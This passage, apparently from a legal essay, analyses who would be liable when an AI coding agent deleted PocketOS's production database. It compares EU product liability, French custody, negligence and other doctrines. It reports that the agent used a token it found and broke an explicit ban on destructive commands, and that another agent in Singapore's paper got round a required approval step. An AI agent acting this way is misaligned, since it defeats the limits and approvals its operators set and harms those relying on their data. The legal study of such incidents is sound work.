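| PocketOS | The task, the project rules and the token | It used the agent to maintain the software it sells | It could not inspect or correct the model |
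| Cursor | The agent's standing instructions, built-in tools and guardrails | It sells the agent | It did not set the task or choose the token |
| Anthropic | The model and the servers that ran it | It earns money from use of the model | It did not know what the token gave access to |

Bertolini's basic idea is that the operator is the last party to deal with the victim, provided it used the system to supply a product or service. This does not fit the incident. The motorists dealt with the rental firms, which had no control over the agent. PocketOS used the agent to work on its software but never dealt with the motorists.

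Bertolini's preferred version, based on the AI Act's roles, gives a better answer. The motorists suffered harm from another business's professional use of an AI system, so they would claim against that business, PocketOS, as the deployer. If PocketOS claimed for its own losses as the user of a branded product, it would sue the provider. But Cursor and Anthropic both count as providers under the AI Act. Parliament's draft would not let PocketOS claim at all, because it does not protect a system's own operator.

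PocketOS seems the best choice for the motorists' claims, since it decided where the agent worked and what it could reach. Cursor is also a reasonable choice, because it sets the guardrails for all its customers and can test them far more thoroughly than a small customer can. Anthropic is the least suitable of the three because it would have to answer for careless deployers, as it would under joint custody. The words "control" and "benefit" describe all three companies, so a statute would have to name the responsible role.

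### Small operators and models they cannot repair

Choosing PocketOS as the responsible operator would make a small company pay for the damage. Crane wrote that some customers could not run their businesses without its software, so a single failure could produce claims from many rental firms and their customers. The operator might also be a private individual, since Parliament's draft expressly allows for operators who are consumers. Bertolini avoids making private individuals liable by using the AI Act's definitions, under which a person who runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer, so the provider would pay instead.

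Under the rule, a company may also have to pay for a flaw that only someone else can correct. Bertolini replies that the operator can seek recourse, much as a shop that compensates a customer for faulty goods can claim against its supplier. An operator that has paid many similar claims can combine them in one action against the manufacturer, negotiate a lower price or change supplier. This answer is convincing for a large business with repeated losses, but less so for PocketOS, which had one accident and would still have to show what went wrong with the model or the agent. Parliament's draft would also require the company to compensate a victim in full before seeking recourse for that payment.

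Insurance would help with the immediate bill, although Parliament acknowledged that insurers lacked the past claims data to assess the risks of AI. Insurance is especially important when the law names only one defendant. If PocketOS were the sole operator and had neither insurance nor enough money, the motorists would go unpaid, even if Cursor and Anthropic could easily afford to compensate them.

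## The case for product liability

Under product liability, the companies that made a dangerous agent pay for the harm it causes, rather than a business like PocketOS that could not repair the agent. In France, product liability has also replaced custody of structure in most claims against manufacturers. The Cour de cassation (2018) settled how the two regimes interact in its 11 July ruling on a farm fire.

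### The power surge and the expired time limit

On 25 June 2008 a fire destroyed a farm building after an accidental surge on the electricity network and the explosion of a nearby transformer. The owner and the insurer knew by February 2009 that the cause was electrical, but they did not sue the network company, ERDF, until June 2013. They sued under the custody clause, and French law generally allows five years for such a claim. A product liability claim expires three years after the victim learns of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, so the case depended on which rule applied.

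The court held that a custody claim against a producer, once the product is in circulation, necessarily rests on a safety defect. It rejected the owner's argument that custody is different from product liability because it depends on what the thing did and not on whether it was as safe as people could expect. The owner therefore could not avoid the three-year limit by suing ERDF as a custodian.

The reasoning comes from *González Sánchez*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 25 April 2002. A Spanish woman had caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion. *Advocate General Geelhoed rejects compensation of a Spanish woman* (Agence Europe, 2001) reports that Spain's older law was more favourable to her than the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The court ruled that the directive could restrict victims' rights under a national system of liability with the same basis as the directive.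 Victims could still bring claims with a different basis, such as fault or a seller's guarantee against hidden defects.

That ruling can make victims worse off, but it follows from the directive's aim of giving producers the same liability everywhere in the EU. Seuba (2002) notes that the court also ruled against France for treating suppliers like producers, even though the French rule gave consumers more protection. If a state could keep a second form of strict liability for the same defects, the directive's time limits and defences would have very little effect.

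The reasoning suits custody of structure well, because someone who claims that a cylinder burst from a bad weld is claiming that the cylinder was unsafe, whatever the law calls the claim. The reasoning is less convincing for custody in general, since a French victim can normally win a custody claim without proving a defect.

### What remains of custody of structure

The 2018 decision protects only producers. A victim can still sue a deployer that did not make the agent, or an owner in the position of the trader whose soya meal caught fire in La Réunion.

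A victim might also argue that the developer of a hosted model should not benefit from the decision, because the developer keeps supervising the model after release. The farm case weakens this argument, because the court applied product liability alone even though ERDF was still running the network when the surge occurred.

The decision suggests that a custody claim against a developer might remain possible for losses outside French product liability, such as a stranded motorist's wasted morning. The owner had also argued that a custody claim for the farm building should remain possible because the 1985 directive does not apply to business property. The Cour de cassation replied that French law had extended product liability to business property, not that the type of loss was irrelevant. A stricter court could still apply the 2018 wording literally and refuse every custody claim against a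 producer after release. Even a sympathetic court would have to accept that software is a thing and that its custody can be divided.

### When a separate fault survives

A victim can also sue the producer for a fault that goes beyond releasing a defective product. The Cour de cassation (2023) applied this rule to the claim of a woman whose heart was damaged by Mediator, a drug she took from 2004 to 2010. An expert panel confirmed in April 2015 that the drug was the cause, but she did not sue until July 2020. The appeal court dismissed the case as too late, reasoning that her complaint about the manufacturer's conduct was really a complaint about the drug's safety. The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment, holding that a producer commits a separate fault if, for example, it keeps a product in circulation despite knowing it is defective, or fails in its duty to monitor the product's risks.

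The EU's Court of Justice accepted the same approach on 26 March 2026 in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a case about a vaccine. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, had expected a major shift in the directive's system if the court followed its Advocate General, who advises it on cases. The court followed the Advocate General on fault, but not on the proposal to loosen time limits for people with progressive illnesses, which is recorded in FRA's *CJEU Case C-388/24 / Opinion* (2025). Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, was not surprised by the judgment and thinks the answer on fault is highly likely to stay the same under the new directive. The ruling on fault changed little for France, because the Mediator decision had already gone as far. Two French lawyers, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product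 Liability and Safety 2026*, read the ruling as also covering breaches of regulatory duties. If they are right, a developer's breach of the AI Act could support a claim for separate fault.

For AI agents, fault liability matters most after the first accident. Suppose Cursor or Anthropic learned that its product sometimes used credentials it found, and kept offering the product unchanged. A later victim could sue the company for that choice under French fault liability, which is not restricted to particular kinds of loss, but would have to prove what the company knew.

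### Software as a product

EU law has no general liability regime specific to AI, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. The closest to a common rule is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

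The new Directive defines a product as any movable and expressly includes electricity and software. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A product liability claim therefore avoids the question of whether a software-only agent is a "thing".

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so also counts, which could apply to a guardrail sold to stop destructive commands. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later, so Railway's decision to make deletions reversible from May would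 not by itself prove that its earlier system was defective.

Several companies can be liable for one agent. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to connect. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. A component can be intangible or a digital service that the product needs to function, so it matters little whether a hosted model counts as software or a service. If Claude's tendency to delete data made Cursor's agent defective, the victim could recover full damages from either Cursor or Anthropic.

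A business may become a manufacturer without selling anything, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If PocketOS had built its own coding agent on a hosted model, it would have been the agent's manufacturer and Anthropic a component manufacturer.

A business also becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A firm that downloads a model and fine-tunes it until its safeguards disappear would probably count as the manufacturer. Like the Florida statute on converted cars, the Directive lets the modifier escape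 liability for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

Dividing custody leaves it unclear who is responsible when the developer fine-tunes a model on its own servers for a deployer. Under the Directive, a developer that performs or authorises the modification keeps control of the product and remains liable.

### Defences and open-source models

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence made sense for goods that the manufacturer no longer controlled once they left the factory. It does not apply when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected service that is still within the manufacturer's control.

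A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time while the product was within its control. A developer might invoke this defence for a new kind of failure, but would find it much harder to use for an agent that ignores a ban on destructive commands, because developers already know that models do not reliably follow instructions. Member states may remove the defence, within limits.

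Anthropic would have a more promising defence as a component manufacturer. It would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the design of Cursor's agent or from Cursor's instructions to Anthropic. The model's record in other companies' agents would be important evidence, as it would be under divided custody.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for research would normally be exempt. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is less likely to be, because supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity. It would also have to show that its licence is free and open-source. Even when the publisher is exempt, a firm that builds the model into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the model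 as a component of that agent.

### Manufacturer's control and custody of structure

Under the Directive, a manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" when it performs, authorises or consents to the connection of a component or the modification of the product. It also has control when it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

| Point | Custody of structure | Manufacturer's control |
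|---|---|---|
| Function | Selects the person who is liable | Extends the liability of a company that is already a manufacturer |
| Basis | Power over the thing's internal make-up | Consent to components or changes, or the ability to supply updates |
| After release | Under Goldman's theory, continues even if the maker can no longer change the thing | Lasts while the manufacturer can still update the product or authorises changes |
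| Holder | Usually the maker, sometimes an owner or trader | The manufacturer only |
| Condition | A dynamism of its own and usually an internal defect | A lack of expected safety, whether in design, instructions or components |
| Several companies | Courts normally look for one custodian of the structure | Each liable company may have to pay the victim in full |
| Losses | In principle, any damage | Only the types of damage that the Directive lists |

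The two ideas agree most closely on hosted models, because the Directive bases continuing responsibility on the ability to change the product after release, which the developer of a hosted model has.

The *Franck* test and the Directive give different results for published weights. Under *Franck*, the publisher has little control over them. The Directive mentions only the ability to supply an update, so on a literal reading a commercial publisher could keep manufacturer's control over every copy for as long as it could issue a better version. A court would do better to ask whether the publisher offered the necessary correction, and not to blame it for copies whose holders ignored the update.

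The Directive has no equivalent of custody of behaviour. PocketOS did not make Cursor's agent, so it would not be liable as the agent's manufacturer for leaving a powerful token in a file. To hold PocketOS responsible for that, a victim would need another rule, such as fault or custody.

### The losses it leaves out

Only natural persons, and parties such as insurers that take over their claims, can claim under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

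The rules for property and data differ slightly. A laptop used for both work and private purposes is covered, because its use is not exclusively professional. A file on that laptop used for both is probably not covered, because the exception for data does not contain the word "exclusively".

Houlié's written question to the French government, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, notes that the directive still excludes pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A victim can recover lost earnings that follow from an injury, but not lost earnings alone.

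Under these rules, nobody in the PocketOS incident would clearly have a claim, even if the agent was plainly defective and the incident had happened in the EU with products released after 8 December 2026. PocketOS and any rental firm that is a company are not natural persons. A sole trader who rents out cars is one, but the booking records were business data. The motorists were also natural persons, but they lost only time and money. Their names and reservations were in the deleted database, but the rental firms were using those data professionally, and Railway recovered them.

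De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, concludes that the reform extends product liability to AI but still has limited ability to compensate victims. This is a fair description of its effect on AI agents, since many of them work on business records, accounts and payments, where an error is likely to cause the kinds of loss the Directive leaves out.

### A crash caused by a missing record

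The result would be very different if somebody had been hurt. Suppose a mechanic had recorded a brake fault in PocketOS's software in March, but the three-month-old copy PocketOS restored did not contain the entry. A rental firm hires out the car on the Saturday, the brakes fail, and the driver breaks a leg.

The motorist could now claim for the injury, lost wages and, if national law allows it, pain and suffering. Cursor would be liable as the agent's manufacturer if the agent was defective and the defect caused the crash. Anthropic would also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. PocketOS could be liable as the manufacturer of the reservation software, on the ground that safe software should not show a car as fit for hire when its maintenance history is incomplete.

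Causation would be the main dispute, because the rental firm could have inspected the car and PocketOS could have warned its customers that recent records were missing. But under the Directive, a manufacturer does not owe less because a third party also contributed to the damage, so Cursor would owe the motorist the full amount if its agent's defect was one of the causes. The token would not reduce the motorist's compensation either, because only fault by the motorist, or by someone for whom the motorist is responsible, can reduce it.

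Once a court has found that a defect in the agent was a cause of the harm, the Directive does not require it to attribute the harm to either the agent's structure or its behaviour, as divided custody does. Product liability is therefore the stronger rule for bodily injury, at least against the companies that made the agent.

### French law after 9 December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and France looks set to miss the deadline. The justice ministry consulted the Paris Bar on a draft in January. On 25 November the government presented a bill to adapt French law to various EU measures (Vie publique, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*). The bill has 52 articles, and parliament has still not adopted the previous bill of the same kind (actuEL Direction juridique, *Un nouveau Dadue, au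 contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, 2026). Even if the new bill included the product liability rules, parliament could hardly pass it in the two weeks before the deadline.

A delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim cannot sue Cursor directly under it. French judges must still interpret the existing Civil Code in line with the Directive, as far as the Code's wording allows. Products released before 9 December remain under the 1985 rules, even if they cause harm later.

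Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, found that the ministry's draft did not mention the loss of non-professional data or deal expressly with companies that make software components. Model developers like Anthropic are such companies. Kowalski recommended that the Paris Bar ask for both to be added, since unclear wording would lead to avoidable lawsuits.

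French law currently covers damage to business property, as the farm case confirmed, and France can probably keep that cover. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not apply to such damage and did not prevent national law from compensating it on the same conditions. The new Directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It forbids states to set a different level of protection for "consumers and other natural persons", so they can still protect companies. A sole trader, such as a small farm's owner, is a natural person. A manufacturer could therefore argue that extra cover for sole traders breaks this rule, but the better view is that the Directive does not regulate this loss for anyone.

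Keeping business property covered by French product liability would not necessarily help PocketOS, since a French court might not treat a deleted database as property. The 2018 decision rejected the farm owner's argument because French product liability was not limited to private property. If parliament introduced that limit, the argument would become much stronger, and businesses might again be able to sue manufacturers as custodians of structure.

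### Design defects and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A product may be defective because of its design or because of inadequate warnings. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published a test for design defects. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Some states instead judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the EU test.

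It is easy to describe an alternative design for the PocketOS agent, in which the software around the model could refuse to send a deletion command until a person approved it. The argument about warnings is less clear. A notice that the agent may use any credential it finds might have led PocketOS to store the token elsewhere, but it would not have helped the motorists. American courts also generally refuse to award damages for pure economic loss in product liability cases, so the motorists would do no better there than under the Directive.

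Courts have disagreed on whether an AI system or algorithm is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-assessment algorithm used in New Jersey's pretrial release decisions was not a product under the state's statute because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot app that her fourteen-year-old son had used before he killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge.

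The distinction in *Garcia* between defects and expression would help people harmed by agents. A chatbot's harmful reply is hard to classify as either. But a command that deletes a storage volume does not express an idea to anyone, so a court could more easily treat it as a product malfunction.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Like the EU Directive, the bill shifts responsibility to a party further down the supply chain when that party substantially modifies the system.

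The August 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how an American jury can divide responsibility between a machine's maker and its user. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury found the car defective and its warnings inadequate, and held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

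The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The percentages look much like a division between structure and behaviour, since the driver was liable for how he used the car and Tesla for how it had designed and presented it. But a French court dividing custody would normally have to choose one cause, and the jury did not have to. The split also reduced what Tesla owed the victims, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation and could not deduct the driver's 67%.

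### Harm without a defect

The main objection to relying on product liability is that an agent can cause harm without being defective. It may correctly follow a mistaken instruction to delete a file, or act sensibly on false information from a website. It may also make a rare mistake that no available design would have prevented. People are entitled to expect reasonable safety rather than perfection, and nobody has yet settled how many errors a reasonably safe agent may make. In France, liability based on custody avoids this difficulty because the victim does not have to prove a defect.

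One reply is that courts should judge the design of the whole agent, not just the single act. Few people would expect a coding agent never to misunderstand its task, but they could reasonably expect one misunderstanding not to destroy a production database in nine seconds. French courts reasoned this way when they held the propane cylinder defective because it lacked safeguards against a predictable mistake. The Directive also eases victims' burden of proof through presumptions of defect and rules on disclosing evidence.

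This reply works well for the PocketOS agent, which broke an explicit ban and could have had an approval step. It works less well for an agent that already has every reasonable safeguard. Suppose such an agent causes serious harm once in a million tasks, while skilled people doing the same work cause it ten times as often. A court could reasonably find no defect, and the injured person would then get nothing from the manufacturer, whereas a custodian or operator under strict liability would still have to pay.

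## The case for negligence

Product liability does not cover a business that merely used a sound agent carelessly. English, Singaporean and American courts would usually turn to negligence, which applies to anyone who caused harm by taking too little care. A claimant could sue PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway on the same basis, and the court would ask what each should reasonably have done.

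### Duty, breach, causation and remoteness

Negligence works best for physical injury, so the easiest case is that of the motorist whose brakes failed because a maintenance record was missing from PocketOS's restored database.

The motorist must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, because no one owes that duty to everyone. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that Singapore courts consider whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, how closely the law connects the two parties, and whether policy weighs against a duty. English courts reason mainly by analogy with earlier cases. PocketOS sells software that firms use to keep vehicle records, so a court could readily find that it owed a duty to the drivers of those vehicles.

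A defendant breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person would in its position. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. PocketOS could have moved a powerful token out of the agent's reach in a few minutes. Requiring approval before every deletion would have been less convenient for Cursor's customers, but that seems a small burden for protecting a production database.

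The breach must also have caused the harm, and the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. More than one company's carelessness can meet this test. The database would have survived if either PocketOS had kept the token elsewhere or Cursor's software had waited for approval. A court could therefore hold both liable without deciding whether the deletion came from the agent's structure or its behaviour. In England, each would owe the motorist the full amount and could claim a contribution from the other.

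Finally, the loss must not be too remote, which means that the defendant should have foreseen that kind of loss, though not necessarily exactly how it would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, PocketOS could not escape liability merely because nobody expected the agent to pick up that particular token.

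### Control as evidence

The best argument for negligence is that it fits each party's liability to what that party could have done. PocketOS could not retrain the model, so no court would blame it for failing to. Anthropic did not know what the token gave access to, so a court would look at how it trained and tested the model to handle destructive commands in general.

A French custodian is liable however carefully it used its control, whereas a company that used its control carefully is not liable in negligence. In negligence, control is only evidence of duty and breach. A company that could have prevented the harm is more likely to owe a duty, and the more easily it could have done so, the more likely its failure was a breach. IMDA reports that the lawyers it consulted generally thought an actor falls short if it has insufficient safeguards within its own area of control. For a deployer,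 this can include choosing poorly where to use the agent.

The Railway deletion shows the advantage of this approach. Railway neither made nor ran the agent, so it fits awkwardly into rules about custodians, operators and manufacturers. A negligence claimant can ask why Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion on its website but gave programs no time. The 48-hour window is good evidence that Railway already had a workable precaution at the time.

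Using control can also create a duty. The UK's legal statement on AI harms suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. *AI liability*, an analysis of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns that developers might avoid fixing problems to escape this duty. But it also argues that failing to update would make an accident more likely, and could itself be a breach if a court found a duty anyway. The EU's product liability directive handles this better because it considers whether a manufacturer is able to supply updates, so a developer gains nothing by withholding them.

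### The UK statement on AI harms

Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it because few courts have yet decided cases about harm caused by AI.

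The statement's main conclusion is that England does not need a new liability regime for AI. Contracts will usually settle who pays within a supply chain, and negligence will usually apply where there is no contract. According to A&O Shearman, the statement distinguishes developers of narrow applications from developers of general-purpose models. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough.

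This distinction would help Anthropic less than it first appears to. Writing and running code is one of the main uses of its models, so it could hardly argue that their use in a coding agent was unforeseeable. It could argue more plausibly that Cursor and PocketOS were responsible for testing the agent in their own systems.

The statement treats an AI system's own acts differently from misuse by an outsider. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the statement considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. For misuse, the statement compares developers to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for stabbings. A developer or deployer would be liable only if the system was obviously dangerous or if it could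 and should have stopped the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. By April 2026 it was plainly foreseeable that a coding agent might run a destructive command against instructions, but less clearly foreseeable that one might use a token for managing web domains to delete a storage volume. The broad description seems right, because a single precaution, such as an approval step, would have guarded against a whole class of such errors. But the statement also says that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops, which somewhat qualifies its "highly likely".

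Proof is another difficulty. A court may draw conclusions against a defendant whose failure to keep records made the cause harder to establish. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the final statement added the option of asking whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage, even if its carelessness alone does not explain it.

### Singapore's paper on AI agents

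Singapore's paper deals specifically with agents. It records discussions among more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics between March and May 2026, and mentions a coding agent's deletion of a company's production database as an example of the problem. Most of the group thought contract and negligence could deal with many cases, although claimants would face serious practical difficulties. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

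The group disagreed about how much to expect of developers and deployers. Some members would expect a developer only to test for general risks and provide guardrails against them, since it cannot anticipate every use. They would expect more of a deployer that applies the model to a particular kind of work. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should therefore build in strong protections and tell other companies what they know about the risks. These views are compatible if a developer's duty covers the model's general tendencies and a deployer's duty covers what it lets the agent access.

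The paper treats unforeseeable acts more carefully than the UK statement does. It distinguishes between foreseeing that an agent might do harm, foreseeing the type of harm, and foreseeing how the harm happens, and notes that the law does not generally require the last. A firm that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it should foresee that the agent could lose people money, and that may be enough.

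One member described an agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval step and released the fix. Some members argued that people already know agents do such things, so agents' unpredictability is foreseeable and those who develop and use them accept the risk.

This argument shows that a company should restrict an agent's powers even when it cannot predict a particular error. But if merely knowing that agents are unpredictable made every kind of harm foreseeable, remoteness would no longer limit liability. The paper accepts that a general-purpose agent may cause an unforeseeable type of harm, and that nobody might be liable for it under present law. It leaves policymakers to decide whether the victim should bear that loss.

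### Why the stranded motorists would lose

The motorists who lost only time and money face a different obstacle, because negligence law does not usually compensate pure economic loss or lost time.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) illustrates the limit on recovering financial loss in negligence. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable that belonged to the electricity board and supplied a steel factory. The factory recovered the value lost when metal in its furnace solidified and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for four other batches it could not process while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

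The rule has two main justifications, though it looks arbitrary from the factory's point of view. First, a single careless act can cost an enormous number of people money. If every customer of every affected business could sue, a contractor with one digger might face claims far beyond what it could insure. Second, businesses can protect themselves through contracts and their own insurance. California's supreme court applied similar reasoning in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when it refused compensation to local businesses that had lost trade after a long gas leak drove residents away.

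PocketOS might argue that deleting its data was damage to property. The English Court of Appeal made that argument harder in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), when it held that a person cannot possess a database the way they possess a physical object. Even if PocketOS won this point, the motorists would not benefit, because they did not own the booking database, just as the steel factory did not own the cable.

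An exception applies when the defendant has assumed responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, for instance by giving advice it knows the claimant will rely on. PocketOS never advised the motorists or dealt with them. A Singapore court could more easily find a duty, since it applies the same test to financial loss as to injury, but the motorists would still have to show a close enough connection with PocketOS or its suppliers. French fault liability has no general bar on recovering financial loss, so the choice between common law and civil law could matter more to these motorists than the choice between fault and strict liability.

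Contract offers a better route. A rental firm that failed to provide a booked car could owe its customer compensation and then claim against PocketOS under their agreement. PocketOS might in turn claim against Cursor. But each contract may limit or exclude liability. A&O Shearman describes application developers as the "squeezed middle", because customers may demand protection that model developers refuse to give. IMDA's group was similarly concerned that consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of the risk.

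### Louisiana's custodian who should have known

Louisiana is the only American state that has tried both approaches on the same text. Article 2317 of its civil code makes people responsible for things in their custody, in words taken from the French clause. Louisiana courts long treated the article as an introduction to other rules, as French courts had before *Teffaine*.

In *Loescher v. Parr* (1975), a tree that looked healthy but was rotten inside fell on a neighbour's car. The Louisiana Supreme Court held the tree's owner liable although the owner had no reason to suspect the rot. Under the court's rule, a victim had to prove that the defendant had custody of the thing, that it had a defect that created an unreasonable risk of harm, and that the defect caused the damage. The custodian could then avoid liability only by proving that the victim's fault, a third person's fault or an irresistible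 force had caused the damage.

This was strict liability, but narrower than the French version, which requires no defect. In *Kent v. Gulf States Utilities* (1982), the same court explained that its version differed from negligence mainly in that the victim did not have to prove the custodian knew of the danger.

The 1996 reform removed that difference. Under Article 2317.1, a custodian is liable only if it knew of the defect, or should have known with reasonable care, and failed to take reasonable care that could have prevented the damage. The tree's owner in *Loescher* would probably win today.

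Louisiana courts accept that several parties can have custody of one thing. To decide whether a party has custody, they consider its right to direct and control the thing and the benefit it gets from the thing. The court in the Citgo refinery case applied this test when it examined whether Jacobs also had custody of the valve. A Louisiana court could in principle find that PocketOS and Cursor both had custody of an agent, if it accepted that software is a thing. Since 1996, however, each defendant has generally owed only its own share of the damages, so a victim may not be fully compensated if one defendant is insolvent.

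Custody still has some use under this rule because it identifies who must look for dangers in a thing, which a common-law court would otherwise have to decide when it considers duty. PocketOS's ban on destructive commands would again be evidence that it knew of the danger, and Cursor and Anthropic would find it even harder to plead ignorance. But victims would lose the main benefit of the French rule, which is that they need not prove what the custodian knew.

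### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Divided custody starts from the parts of an agent, while Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from how the human and the agent planned the work together. Yao proposes that courts determine this from the log of their interaction, and distinguishes three categories. In pure tool use, the human decides every step. Collaborative planning takes two forms: either the agent carries out the human's goal, or the human follows the agent's advice. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues aims that no human gave it.

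| Interaction | Existing doctrine that Yao applies | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Agent plans how to reach the human's goal | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the method |
| Human follows the agent's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the interface hid its uncertainty; the professional if they ignored clear warnings |
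| Autonomous drift | An employee's "frolic", then strict product liability | The developer |

A "frolic" is a departure from work so complete that the employer is no longer liable for the employee's actions. Yao applies the idea to a companion chatbot that moves, unprompted, towards encouraging self-harm. For collaborative planning, Yao uses the case of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had set the goal but not the method, so Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

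Courts would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. They would ask whether the log contains a human goal, whether a chain of smaller aims or tool calls connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. Steps that are irreversible or affect third parties are high-risk.

The PocketOS deletion probably counts as collaborative planning. PocketOS had set a goal, and the agent ran into a credential problem while pursuing it. If the log shows that the agent deleted the volume to solve that problem, the deletion was an unauthorised method, not a new goal. It also appeared irreversible at the time, and nobody confirmed it beforehand. Yao's test would therefore favour holding Cursor responsible, because it built the agent without an effective approval step. PocketOS might still be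 partly responsible because of its broad token, although it had not knowingly granted the power to delete production data.

Examining a single step is better than asking whether a whole agent failed in its structure or its behaviour, but the distinction between collaborative planning and drift is less reliable. An agent can produce a chain of reasoning for almost anything it does, and the written reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Yet under Yao's test, a court applies the control test if it finds such a chain and holds the developer strictly liable if it finds none.

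The comparison with independent contractors is also incomplete. People who hire a careless contractor can often avoid liability because the victim can sue the contractor instead. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so the victim cannot sue it. Yao would have the victim turn to the developer or deployer, which may be the right answer, but it does not follow from contractor law.

Yao's practical proposal survives these objections. Under a "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to require confirmation before high-risk acts, show how uncertain the agent's advice is, check during long tasks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable logs. If the company that controls the logs lacks an adequate record, a court could infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to prove it was not responsible. Judges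 can check for these features more easily than they can examine a neural network.

### The deployer as principal

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would give a simpler result. If the agent is like an employee, PocketOS is its principal and is liable for harm the agent causes in the course of its work. An employee who uses an unauthorised method is normally still acting within the job, so the ban on destructive commands would not protect PocketOS. Yao would hold Cursor mainly responsible for the unapproved deletion, whereas agency law would hold PocketOS responsible, which resembles the single-operator rule.

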